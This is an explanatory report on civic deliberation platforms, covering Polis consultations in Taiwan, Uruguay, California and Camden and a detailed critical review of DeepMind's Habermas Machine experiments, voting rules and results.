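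Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who later became Taiwan's digital minister, helped moderate the public meeting on 27 August 2015. The points of consensus from Polis helped set its agenda. Tang counted 1,875 attendees, most of them presumably by livestream. Ministries, Uber, the city's largest taxi company and a taxi drivers' association sent representatives.

Each side made promises, which Shareable reports:

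- Uber would encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and would review its liability insurance with the transport minister.
- The drivers' association was willing to work with UberTAXI, Uber's service for hailing ordinary taxis, on terms both sides could accept.
- Taiwan Taxi Fleet, the taxi company, would improve its service in return for prices that varied with demand.

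On 23 May 2016, almost nine months later, the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. From July, taxis no longer had to be yellow, and the rules allowed "high-end" services that took bookings through an app, provided they didn't undercut existing taxis.

These rules match the Polis results only loosely. Allowing app-based services under conditions fits the broad support for letting Uber stay under fair rules. But a minimum price isn't among the points of agreement that Small and colleagues list, and several participants had praised Uber for being cheap. A minimum price protects taxi companies and may have come from the talks with them or from the ministry. One statement in the conversation was that taxis should stay yellow so that passengers could tell them apart.

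Uber's drivers didn't promptly become licensed taxi operators either. Fines were still rising when Shareable published its account in mid-2016. Uber suspended its service in Taiwan in February 2017, after the government increased the maximum fine, and returned two months later, working with licensed car rental companies. It moved its drivers into the taxi system only after the ministry tightened the rules for rental cars in 2019. This was roughly what Uber had promised in 2015 to encourage them to do.

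The Computational Democracy Project says in *Data exports from "open data" Polis conversations* that the consultation "led to the successful regulation of Uber in Taiwan". This makes the link sound much more direct than it was. Tang made the more modest claim that the process of public discussion was at least as valuable as anything it produced.

Taiwan would almost certainly have regulated Uber without Polis. Three ministries had asked for help with the problem, and participants' comments mention an existing order to suspend Uber's business and an appeal that the ministry had rejected. Polis is more likely to have influenced the other half of the package, the looser rules for taxis. The government could have punished Uber without changing anything about taxis, but one of the most popular Polis statements was that it should respond to Uber by improving them. However, taxi companies had their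 own reasons to want looser rules, and they were also at the meeting.

There is also some academic support for the claim that the government acted on the results. Moats and Tseng, citing Tseng's earlier research on vTaiwan, write that the consensus entered the legislative process and led the ministry to revise several clauses. They are critical of how Polis handled the case, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its effect.

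### vTaiwan after Uber

vTaiwan dealt with other subjects, including Airbnb, online alcohol sales and the sharing of sexual images without consent. Accounts differ widely on how many. Small and colleagues write that facilitators used Polis to examine opinion "across hundreds of issues". *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* refers to dozens of issues and more than 200,000 participants. The most common figure is 26 issues by 2018, about 80% of which led to government action.

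The total of 200,000 participants is hard to reconcile with the 26 issues. It implies an average of nearly 7,700 people per issue, four times as many as voted on Uber, the case people usually cite for its broad participation. The total could be right if it includes people who watched a livestream or visited the site, but then it is a poor measure of how many took part in making a decision.

The claim that 80% of vTaiwan's issues led to government "action" comes from its own organisers, and the Computational Democracy Project doesn't repeat it in its account of the process. For 26 issues, that would be about 21 cases, and "action" could mean anything from a law that adopts every point of consensus to official guidelines that adopt one. Checking the claim would require a list of the issues, the points participants agreed on, and what the government did about each point.

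Even a carefully documented 80% wouldn't show that vTaiwan changed the government's mind. If ministries mostly bring questions on which they already intend to make rules, as they did with Uber, most cases will end in rules whatever the public says. A better test would be whether the government acted in cases where the public wanted something the ministry had opposed.

vTaiwan did have one feature that most consultations lack. According to the Computational Democracy Project, staff at any agency with the power to change the policy had to take part, and they received training for it. This obliged officials to listen, although it didn't oblige them to agree.

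After 2018 the government's attention moved towards Join, a platform for petitions and consultation. The Computational Democracy Project says that more than half of Taiwan's population has interacted with Join, and Small and colleagues were already calling it vTaiwan's successor in 2021. vTaiwan continued, and *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) examines a more recent consultation in which its organising committee collected votes through Polis and Mentimeter, a live polling tool. This shows that volunteers could still run the process, but government uptake depends on whether ministries were still bringing it questions and answering the results.

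### Consultations outside Taiwan

Governments and civic groups elsewhere have since tried Polis or similar methods. The organisers' own figures for the main cases are:

| Case | Who ran it | Participants | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling Green, Kentucky, 2018 | American Assembly, a civic organisation | About 2,000 | What should change in the area? |
| Uruguay, before the 2022 referendum | A team from the national university and others | 16,499 | What do people think of the contents of a disputed law? |
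| Engaged California, 2025 | State government | More than 900 | What do fire survivors need most for recovery? |
| Engaged California, 2026 | State government | Open survey, then a random sample | What should government do about AI's economic effects? |
| Camden, London, from 2025 | Demos, a think tank, with the council and others | More than 1,200, then 41 of them | What would matter most to you in adult social care? |

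In Uruguay, a new government put its programme into a single urgent bill of around 500 articles, and opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum. The Computational Democracy Project's *Featured Case Studies* describes how a team of 13 set up Polis alongside the campaign because a yes-or-no vote could reveal little about what people thought of each part. Participants cast more than 295,557 votes, about 18 each. Public safety divided people most, but they agreed on several other topics.

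The referendum took place in March 2022 and concerned 135 of the law's articles, though the project dates it to early 2021 and says it covered the whole bill. Voters narrowly kept the articles. Nobody had given the Polis results a role in the decision, and the project claims only that the points of agreement "could serve as bridges" between the two sides. The Uruguay case shows that Polis can attract far more people than it did in vTaiwan's Uber case and can separate the parts of a law that voters had to judge as a package. It doesn't show a government acting on Polis results, since the government kept a law it already had.

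About 3% of Bowling Green's 65,000 residents took part, a high turnout for a city of its size. American Assembly wanted to test whether the idea of a divided America held at the local level, and it found agreement on traffic, conflicts of interest and internet services. The Computational Democracy Project says that residents used the results to hold officials accountable, but it doesn't name an official, a promise or a decision. Without an example, it's impossible to assess whether the city would have acted anyway. The residents' demands were specific enough to compare with the city's later record, for example on recusing officials with a financial interest in a project.

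Vague claims of influence are common in the project's list. The project says that a New Zealand agency used Polis to help create national policy, but doesn't say which policy. Austria's climate assembly used Polis to consult more than 5,000 people beyond its 84 members, and its recommendations went to parliament in July 2022. Recommendations have to reach parliament before it can adopt them, but that is much easier than getting them adopted. None of the ten summaries on the page mentions a specific law or policy that a government adopted because of a Polis conversation, although the project makes that claim about Uber elsewhere.

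### Engaged California

California launched Engaged California in 2025 and first used it to consult people affected by that January's fires in the Los Angeles-area communities of Altadena and Pacific Palisades. More than 900 people wrote over 1,300 comments, weighed 19 policy options and produced an action plan. The state used AI to help turn the comments into recommendations linked to what people had written. Staff moderated fewer than 5% of posts, and most of those were spam. This is encouraging for a discussion among people who had just lost their homes.

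The strongest claims about its effects come from a 2026 *Los Angeles Times* article by Jeffery Marino, who runs the state office responsible, and Micah Weinberg, a scholar who helped design the programme. They write that the plan is "visibly shaping decisions" on fire-resistant building standards, faster permits and moving power lines underground.

A government would probably do those things anyway after a fire that destroyed thousands of homes. Faster permitting began before the consultation did, when Governor Gavin Newsom suspended some permit requirements for rebuilding by executive order in January 2025, within a week of the fires starting. The action plan may have changed the details or the order of priorities, but to show that, the state would have to publish its intentions from before and after it read the plan.

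Weinberg (2025) was more cautious when writing alone in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*. He thought the fire consultation had reached different groups reasonably well in the time available, but still needed a truly representative mix of people. He added that such brief, text-based exchanges are generally not enough to resolve complicated trade-offs. By 2026 he and Marino were writing that the survivors "made trade-offs" and that their plan read like a governing document. The consultation drew about one and a half comments per person, so his earlier judgement seems closer to the truth.

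According to Marino and Weinberg, outside scholars evaluate each Engaged California consultation. This would be a clear improvement on most Polis cases, where the same people often develop, organise and evaluate. There is some overlap here too, since Tang advises the programme. In 2025 Weinberg was still recommending that the state set up independent evaluation, track the programme's effects on policy, and regularly publish reports linking what participants said to what officials did.

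After the fires, the state invited its roughly 247,000 employees to suggest ways to make government more efficient. In spring 2026 it opened a survey on AI and jobs to all Californians, with video discussions among a random and representative group to follow in June. The organisers wanted participants to face choices such as whether to protect existing jobs or speed up retraining, and whether to tax the AI industry or protect California's lead in it.

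This design addresses Weinberg's two main criticisms of the fire consultation, because it selects participants for the video discussions at random and requires them to talk to one another. But influence will be harder to detect than with fire recovery. A survivor who asks for underground power lines can see in a few years whether the state has buried them. A recommendation like "speed up retraining" could describe almost any programme the state was already funding, so the recommendations will be a fair test of influence only if they include something that officials had not planned or had resisted.

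### The Camden trial

In the London borough of Camden, Demos is testing a more elaborate combination of mass participation and a small group. The trial is part of Waves, a €1 million project that also involves South Staffordshire Council. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* described the trial in January 2026, when it was in the third of four phases.

In the first phase, more than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. Organisers then drew 41 of those residents at random, balanced to reflect Camden's population, for three online sessions. The wider public was then invited to comment on the group's ideas, and in the last phase the group would consider those comments and reach its conclusions.

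This arrangement partly answers Lafont's objection that a mini-public leaves everyone else behind, since other residents can react before the group finishes. It doesn't remove self-selection, though. The 41 were a random sample of people who had volunteered to answer a question about social care, and balancing them by age or ethnicity can't correct for a stronger interest in the subject.

The sessions also tested whether small groups could manage without a trained facilitator, which matters for cost. Software nudged people who hadn't spoken. Between 83% and 93% of participants, depending on the session, felt they had opportunities to share their views. But Demos staff heard long silences, and some participants found 10 to 15 minutes without a facilitator too long. Demos concluded that "the jury's still out".

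After running a Polis conversation on political campaigning with a nationally representative sample of 997 people in 2020, Demos researchers wrote that the main difficulty would be "making the case for opinions generated here to become policy and legislation". In Camden, the council responsible for social care belongs to the partnership, so the residents' conclusions will reach a body that can act on them. When Demos wrote its account, the council had no final conclusions to accept or reject. A council that joins a trial about social care may already be planning changes to it, so the most informative result would be Camden's response to a recommendation that required spending it hadn't planned.

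## How does the Habermas Machine write a statement a group will accept?

The Habermas Machine drafts many statements, predicts how each member of a group would rank them, and uses those predicted rankings as votes in an election among the drafts. The members then vote on a few of the winners themselves. Language models both read what participants write and draft the statements, whereas Polis never analyses what participants write. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, which *Science* published in October 2024.

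### What a participant does

A session lasted about an hour and covered three questions about British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Groups usually had five members. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Everyone gets five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average was 65.
2. The machine returns four group statements. Participants rate how strongly they agree with each one and how good its argument is regardless of their own view, and then rank all four.
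3. The winning statement goes back to the group, and everyone writes a private critique of it.
4. The machine writes revised statements, using the opinions, the critiques and the first winner. Participants rate and rank these too.
5. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised winner.

Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. The builders modelled the procedure on caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each party privately and then proposes something all of them might accept.

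### The simulated election

The Habermas Machine uses two language models, both versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model. The larger one, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes the question and everyone's opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.

The Habermas Machine's smaller model, a personalised reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, takes the question, one person's opinion and one candidate statement, and predicts, as a score, how much that person would agree with the statement. For five people and 16 candidates, it produces 80 scores. The system uses each person's scores to rank the candidates, combines the five rankings with the Schulze method, a social choice rule, and returns the winning statement.

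The system repeats this process until it has four winning statements. Participants vote on only those four, because predicted votes have already eliminated the other 60 of the 64 drafts. Predicted votes are a basic part of this design, whereas Polis's developers have listed them as a possible addition. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the machine infers what people want, while other systems ask them directly.

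If the reward model wrongly predicts a participant's preferences from their paragraph, the draft they would have liked best may never reach them. Their real vote can't correct this, because they can choose only among the drafts they are shown. Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2026 that participants could see and correct these predictions, but the experiments didn't include this.

The election's result also depends on how varied the drafts are. The builders made sure that the model didn't submit the same draft twice, but did nothing else to make the 16 drafts varied or representative. *Habermolt* describes an alternative in which AI agents acting for the participants can add their own statements when they judge that an important position is missing. Every agent then ranks all the statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner as before.

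### Why similar drafts must not split the vote

When one model writes sixteen drafts from the same five opinions, the drafts will often be similar. For example, if a group is discussing speed limits near schools, drafts A1 and A2 might both propose a lower limit in slightly different words, while draft B proposes keeping the current limit.

| Ranking | Number of people |
|---|---|
| A1, then A2, then B | 2 |
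| A2, then A1, then B | 1 |
| B, then A1, then A2 | 2 |

Three of the five people want a lower limit. If the machine counted only first choices, A1 would get two votes, A2 one and B two, so A1 and B would tie. Without A2, A1 would beat B by three votes to two. The group's wishes are the same in both cases, so the tie arises only because the model wrote the proposal twice.

The Schulze method compares the drafts in pairs instead. A1 beats B by 3 to 2 and beats A2 by 4 to 1. Since A1 wins against every other draft, it wins the election.

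Sometimes no draft beats all the others. Suppose nine people rank drafts P, Q and R. Four rank them P, Q, R, three rank them R, P, Q, and two rank them Q, R, P. P beats Q by 7 to 2, Q beats R by 6 to 3, and R beats P by 5 to 4, so each draft loses to another. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, and a chain's strength is the smallest winning vote in it. The chain from P to R through Q has a strength of 6, the smaller of 7 and 6. R's only route to P is its direct win, with a strength of 5, so P ranks above R. By the same reasoning, P ranks above Q, 7 to 5, and wins.

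Markus Schulze, who invented the method, proves in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) that it always elects the draft that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. He also proves that it satisfies "independence of clones", which matters for near-duplicates. Drafts count as clones if nobody ranks another draft between them, as with A1 and A2 in the example. Adding a clone can't change whether the winner comes from that set of drafts or from outside it. But the guarantee no longer applies if even one person ranks B between A1 and A2. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* calls the property brittle because similar drafts are rarely exact clones in practice.

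### Why the machine uses rankings instead of scores

An earlier system had the same basic parts but added up the predicted scores. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also had a 70-billion-parameter model write 16 candidates and a reward model predict each person's agreement. There was no critique round. To combine the scores, they used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

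*W* = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α))

*u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the predicted scores of the *n* members, and α sets how much extra weight the lowest scores get. With α = 0, *W* is the ordinary average, which the team called utilitarian. As α grows, *W* approaches the lowest score in the group, which they called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. If three people would give one draft 7, 7 and 1 and another 5, 5 and 4, the first draft ranks higher by average and the second by lowest score.

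Bakker's team mainly used the average. They also tried other methods, but found no reliable difference in the average rating or in the most dissatisfied member's rating. One possible reason is that in about half the groups, everyone started on the same side of the question.

Adding up scores assumes that a 6 from one person means the same as a 6 from another. It also rewards exaggeration. Suppose four people honestly score draft X at 5 and draft Y at 4, while a fifth honestly scores X at 3 and Y at 5. X wins by 23 to 21. If the fifth person exaggerates and scores X at 1 and Y at 7, Y wins by 23 to 21. In a ranking, the fifth person can only put Y above X, which is already their honest order, so X wins by 4 to 1 either way.

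Rankings make manipulation harder but don't rule it out. In the speed-limit example, B's two supporters can't make B win however they rank the drafts, because the other three people prefer both other drafts to B. But if the two falsely rank A2 above A1, A2 beats A1 by 3 to 2 and wins. The simulated election predicts votes from what people wrote, so someone could also write a more extreme opinion than they hold in the hope of shifting their predicted ranking.

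### What the rule does for minorities

A ranking doesn't record how strongly people feel, so a narrow majority with a mild preference can defeat a minority with an intense one. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* argues that this makes the Schulze method a poor fit for finding common ground. It gives the example of a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If 51 out of 100 people slightly prefer the insult and are indifferent among the other statements, the insult wins.

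They propose a different standard, the proportional veto core, which gives every group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer the same 70% or more of the alternatives to that statement. In the example, the other 49 people prefer 99% of the statements to the insult, and they need to prefer only a little over 51% to block it.

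The researchers tested voting rules by having a language model simulate people ranking statements on six political topics. They measured roughly what share of voters they would have to ignore so that nobody could veto the winner. On abortion, this share averaged 1.1% for the Schulze method, 0.08% for a rule designed around the veto and 6.1% for a statement chosen at random. The order was similar on the other topics, and the Schulze method did better than counting first choices on all six.

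These figures suggest that the Schulze method usually comes close to the veto standard, at least with simulated voters. The objection is mainly about rare cases, where a good average does not help the affected minority. The rule is a separate component, so replacing it would be fairly easy. Tessler and colleagues present this as an advantage, since organisers could choose a rule that gives minorities more weight.

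### How participants trained the models

The builders trained both models on what people did in earlier sessions. The *Science* paper reports 2,473 participants in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. The builders' 2026 paper reports 2,110 participants, who may be a subset of these, but neither paper explains the difference.

In each round of training, new participants rated the drafting model's statements for quality, and the developers trained it further on the statements that scored well, a process called supervised fine-tuning. According to *habermas machine*, a forum post based on the paper's supplementary materials, there were three rounds with about 5,000 examples each, and a statement needed an average quality rating of more than 5 out of 7 to be included.

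The builders used ratings of quality, not agreement, at this step. Bakker and colleagues, who made the same choice in 2022, explain that they wanted the drafts to keep taking different stances so that the later selection step had a range to choose from.

The reward model learned from rankings. A participant who ranks four statements has in effect compared six pairs, and the model learned to predict which statement in each pair the person had put higher. The builders used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

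Probability that a person prefers X to Y = *e*^(score of X) / (*e*^(score of X) + *e*^(score of Y))

If X scores 2 and Y scores 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers X is about 73%.

This specialised training let the small reward model predict participants' rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that the builders had given instructions but not fine-tuned. The comparison is from 2024, so it doesn't show how a current general-purpose model would do.

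### What happened when the builders removed each part

To find out which parts mattered, the builders ran sessions in which the four statements came from four versions of the system:

- the full machine
- fine-tuned drafting without the simulated election
- the simulated election with an untuned drafting model
- the untuned model alone

Because the same people ranked all four statements, differences between groups couldn't explain the results. These sessions involved 1,692 participants in 349 groups. Tessler and colleagues say that the simulated election contributed most to the statements that groups endorsed highly.

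The results in Bakker and colleagues' 2022 study look different. Selecting among 16 drafts raised agreement by 0.12 on the scale of their statistical model, compared with a single draft from the same fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning had a larger effect, 0.40, compared with an untuned model given a few examples. They didn't test selection without fine-tuning, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but the value of selecting among drafts seems to depend on the rest of the system.

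Another experiment tested whether the critiques themselves improve the revised statement, since people might prefer it just because it comes later and they have put more work into it. The 245 participants wrote critiques, then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. They ranked that version's statements higher, even when the analysis controlled for length.

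The machine's statements reflected what the particular group had written, and were not just pleasant statements that any group would like. Bakker and colleagues tested this by secretly leaving out some members' opinions. Those members agreed with the result less than the members whose opinions the model had received, by a modest half a point or so on a seven-point scale, although they rated its quality about the same.

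The machine can also introduce new ideas. *habermas machine* describes a session on compulsory voting in which the full machine's first statement won. It leaned against compulsion and suggested that the government find other ways to raise turnout, an idea none of the five participants had proposed. In the second round the winner came from the version without the election, though all the revised drafts were very similar. One session is weak evidence of how often either of these things happens. A compromise that nobody in the group thought of is useful only if the members examine it as a new proposal, but they may mistake it for a summary of their own views.

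### What the machine does not do

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, keep people on topic or moderate what they write. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed or harmful opinions can lead to an ill-informed or harmful group statement. Their main precaution was to vet the questions in advance. The training offers little protection because it rewards statements that participants like. If four people out of five share a mistaken belief about what a policy costs, a draft that corrects the mistake will probably do worse in the simulated election than one that repeats it.

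The Habermas Machine doesn't supply evidence. Unlike people in a citizens' assembly or a Deliberative Poll, its users have only five minutes and whatever they already know. Tessler and colleagues (2026) consider adding an AI assistant to answer factual questions, but warn that it could steer people towards a conclusion through its choice of facts. They recommend using the machine as part of a larger process.

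Participants also don't talk to one another. A cyclist who wants to know why a driver opposes a lower speed limit can read any of the driver's reasons that remain in the group statement, but can't ask the driver. The builders see some advantages in keeping participants apart, because people may be more honest when nobody in the group can judge them. However, participants have little chance to build trust or empathy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe (2025) that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together.

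## What did the Habermas Machine experiments show?

In the Habermas Machine experiments, groups in the United Kingdom preferred the machine's statements to those of briefly trained human mediators by 56% to 44%. Group members also ended up a little less divided, though most of the time they said their view hadn't changed. Tessler and colleagues collected the data between January and August 2023. They publicly registered their sample sizes and main analyses, which made it harder to select favorable results later.

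In the abstract, Tessler and colleagues write that 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to the human ones. That total covers the whole project, including the people whose sessions supplied training data. Only 439 people took part in the comparison with human mediators, and about 75 of those were the mediators. The seven experiments that tested the machine, three of which shared a design, involved about 2,950 people:

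| Experiment | Participants | What the team compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mediators | 439 in 75 groups | A statement by the machine and one by a person | Members preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
| Three main cohorts | 1,692 in 349 groups | Members' positions before and after using the machine | Group agreement rose by 5.9 to 9.3 points |
| Critiques withheld | 245 in 50 groups | Revised statements from versions with and without access to the critiques | Members ranked the version with access higher |
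| Opinion exposure | 372 in 75 groups | Positions before and after reading one another's opinions | Group agreement did not change |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Positions on nine questions, before and after using the machine | Opinion shifted on five questions |

### The contest with human mediators

Each group in this experiment had about six members, and the team picked one at random to be the mediator. Mediators received instructions on how to write a good group statement and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for writing statements that the group preferred. In each of four rounds, the other members wrote their opinions and then saw one statement by the machine and one by their mediator.

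The machine won 56% of these comparisons. Using a statistical model that allows for the same people judging several pairs, the team estimated its chance of winning at 57.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.5% to 61.4%. The machine's statements also had 36% greater odds of a higher endorsement rating from members and 54% greater odds of a higher quality rating.

The machine's statements averaged 126 words, against 105 for the mediators' statements, and length affected both the rankings and the ratings. Tessler and colleagues report that the machine's advantage in endorsement remained after they controlled for length. They make that claim only for endorsement in the main article, so part of the 56% preference for the machine's statements may reflect a liking for longer answers.

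The experiment compared the machine with members of the public who had a few minutes to do an unfamiliar writing task. A professional mediator would normally ask people questions, find out what they could live with, and try again if a first proposal failed. None of that was possible here because the experiment left out the critique phase. The result shows that the machine is somewhat better than motivated beginners at turning five paragraphs into one, but it is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with a professional using their usual methods.

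But leaving out the critique phase handicapped the machine too. In the three main cohorts, members preferred the revised statement to the statement that won the first round 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. The experiment with withheld critiques showed that this wasn't only because the revised statement came later. Nobody knows whether a second round would have helped the human mediators more or less than it helped the machine.

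Beginner mediators are the relevant comparison for many organisers, because a council that wants to run 200 small groups can't hire 200 professionals. Tessler and colleagues play down the machine's "potentially 'superhuman' mediation" and stress that it produces a statement in seconds.

### What outside raters thought of the statements

The team also asked 155 people who hadn't been in the groups to score the statements on nine qualities, with five raters for each statement. These raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical and better at capturing the majority's view. They were less likely to think the machine's statements expressed the writer's personal opinion.

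The raters saw no statistically detectable difference on three other qualities:

- whether the statement was a fair summary of the opinions
- whether it included the minority's view
- whether it was polarising

In the one-page summary of their article, Tessler and colleagues write that outside judges rated the machine's statements higher for "perceived fairness". This result deserves more attention than it has received, because fairness and the treatment of the minority matter most in a mediator. The closest support for it in the article is a result about whether the writer's personal opinion showed in the statement, but a statement can hide its writer's opinion and still leave out half of what the group said.

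Some of the differences the raters saw are also weakly supported. Except for clarity and informativeness, the *P* values were between 0.022 and 0.037. Testing nine independent qualities at the usual 5% threshold gives a 37% chance of at least one false positive, even if none of them really differs. Unless the team had already corrected for this, only the finding on clarity and informativeness is secure.

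### Did the groups become less divided?

Before and after each session, members rated a position statement, such as "Taxes are too high", for each question. Group agreement is the gap between the share of members on one side and the share on the other. In a group of five with nobody neutral, a 3–2 split gives 20 points, a 4–1 split 60 and a 5–0 split 100. One person changing sides usually moves the score by 40 points.

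Group agreement rose by 8.6 points in the first main cohort, 9.3 in the second and 5.9 in the third, an average of about eight. An eight-point rise is equivalent to one person in every fifth group switching to the larger side, with no one else switching. Small shifts like this can still change a group's result. In the first cohort, the share of groups with all members on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

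A group counts as unanimous here if all its members are on the same side of neutral. All five members may agree that taxes are too high but disagree about which tax to cut or whether the matter is urgent. More than a fifth of the groups were already unanimous at the start, so they had no division to reduce.

Members' own accounts suggest that their views moved less than the word "converging" in the abstract implies. They said their view hadn't changed after 60.3% of rounds, had moved closer to the group's opinion after 30.1%, and had moved in some other way after 4.6%. But after two-thirds of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current perspective better than their own original opinion did.

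These answers are compatible, because a longer statement with a qualification that participants hadn't thought of may express their view better than their own hurried paragraph did. High endorsement is therefore partly a sign of good drafting, which is useful to a group that needs a text but is not the same as persuading people.

Members who strongly endorsed the final statement moved further towards the other members' starting positions. Tessler and colleagues take this to suggest that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. The cause could also run the other way, because people already moving towards the group's view have more reason to endorse a statement of it.

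All the ratings come from the beginning and end of sessions of about an hour, so they can't show whether any of the changes lasted.

### Was it the machine, or just hearing other opinions?

The group statements contained other members' views, so people might have converged because they learned what the others thought. To test this, the team recruited 372 more people, in 75 groups, who read and rated one another's opinions but never saw a group statement. Their group agreement fell by half a point, which was not statistically significant. The difference from the groups that used the machine was significant (*P* = 0.006).

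In the study's most useful control, people read each other's opinions without an AI synthesis, but couldn't reply, ask questions or respond to objections. Tessler and colleagues describe this too generously in the one-page summary, where they say that division didn't fall when people "directly exchanged views, unmediated", which sounds like a conversation. The result shows that reading an AI's synthesis of a group's opinions changes views more than reading the opinions separately. It doesn't show that the machine works better than talking, because members didn't talk to each other in any of the experiments.

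The control also left out the critique phase. People who used the machine wrote a second paragraph and judged a second set of statements, so they spent more time thinking about each question. That extra thought could have changed some minds even without the group statement.

The contest with human mediators offers some evidence against this explanation, because it had no critique phase either. When a group preferred the human's statement, members' views converged about as much as they did with the machine. So neither the critique phase nor the AI may be necessary for convergence. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may come from caucus mediation itself, whether the mediator is a person or a machine.

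This comparison was exploratory, though, and the rounds that humans won weren't a random sample. Members may have already been close to agreement in those rounds, making it easier for an amateur to write a statement everybody liked. A stronger test would randomly assign groups to receive only human statements or only the machine's, and compare how much their members' views changed.

The forum post *habermas machine* concludes that the machine slightly outperforms human mediators at writing statements people prefer and does about as well at increasing group agreement. If the two were equally good at bringing people together, the case for the machine would rest on its speed and cost.

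### Majorities and minorities

Of the 1,047 rounds in the main cohorts, 803 began with some disagreement. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, while the minority grew less often, in 20% to 26%.

If people changed their minds at random, majorities would tend to shrink. In a group split four to one, for example, four people can leave the majority but only one can join it. Majorities in the experiments grew instead, so people in the minority must have been much more likely to switch sides than people in the majority. This could be because the larger side more often had the better reasons, or because people don't like being the odd one out. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

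The team also measured how much weight the group statements gave to each side. They did this in four steps:

1. A language tool called a sentence encoder turned every opinion and group statement into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers.
2. The same tool converted two short texts, one agreeing with the position on the question and one disagreeing. The line between them became a scale from "disagree" to "agree".
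3. Each opinion and group statement received a score according to where it fell on that scale.
4. A regression estimated which mixture of the majority's and the minority's scores came closest to the score of the group statement.

Suppose the majority's opinions average +1 on the scale and the minority's average −1. A statement that gives the minority a weight of 0.29 scores (0.71 × 1) + (0.29 × −1) = 0.42. With a weight of 0.36, the score falls to 0.28, closer to the minority's average.

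Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the first group statements gave them a proportional weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority then objects, and the machine revises the statement to address the objections. They say this avoids the "tyranny of the majority".

The measure is reasonable but rough. The scores explain 41% of the variation in how people rated their own positions, so they miss much of what people meant. They also show only where a text stands between yes and no, not whose reasons it contains. A revision that simply became vaguer could land nearer the middle of the scale, which the calculation would treat as more weight for the minority. The outside raters, who read the statements as ordinary people would, didn't find that the machine's statements included the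 minority's view more than the human mediators' did.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well other language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one on tariffs and one on how AI is changing people's lives. Every model represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well than everyone else. These models wrote ordinary summaries, without a simulated election or a round of critiques, so the finding doesn't contradict the Habermas Machine's. It does suggest that language models don't automatically give minorities proportionate weight, and that a consultation using a different model would have to check whether it does.

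### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of the participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform. For the last experiment, the team recruited 200 people through the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that finds members for citizens' assemblies. The group matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region, but party and political outlook aren't among the listed characteristics. These people met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups, using the same procedure as before.

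They endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the earlier participants had, and group agreement rose again. Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the team could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. Support for five positions increased:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
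| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Two of these positions, on asylum and national pride, went from minority to majority support. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but that change wasn't statistically significant. Opinion on Brexit didn't change. The evidence is strong for the shifts on prisons and asylum (*P* < 0.001) and much weaker for the other three. The analysis was exploratory.

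Tessler and colleagues connect these shifts to Habermas's idea that people who debate freely will tend towards a common position. Another possibility is that the language model was biased and moved people's views in the direction of its bias. Most of the five shifts were in a direction that people in Britain would usually associate with the left, but those on national pride and childcare were not.

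The team tested for this by checking whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side also moved further towards agreeing. The relationship was positive but not significant (*b* = 0.11, *P* = 0.15). Judging from the published figures, the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.26, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a modest one. The one-page summary's claim that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI" is therefore stronger than the test can support. The test also measures only which side a statement was on, so it wouldn't detect a model that gave good arguments for one side and weak ones for the other.

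The assembly had no comparison group answering the same nine questions without the machine. Some people might have become more sympathetic to prisoners or asylum seekers simply by spending five minutes writing down their reasons. A comparison group would have shown how much of the change came from that.

The experiment was also more limited than the word "assembly" suggests, because participants heard no experts and spent about 20 minutes on each question. It does show that the increase in group agreement wasn't confined to people who do paid tasks on a crowdsourcing platform.

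### Do people trust the machine for the wrong reasons?

In May 2025, *Science* published a letter by the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg about why participants rated the machine so highly. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they argue that people may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective, and that this trust might depend on misunderstanding the builders' design choices, such as the ranking method and the tuning of the models. They call for more research into how such perceptions affect the outcome.

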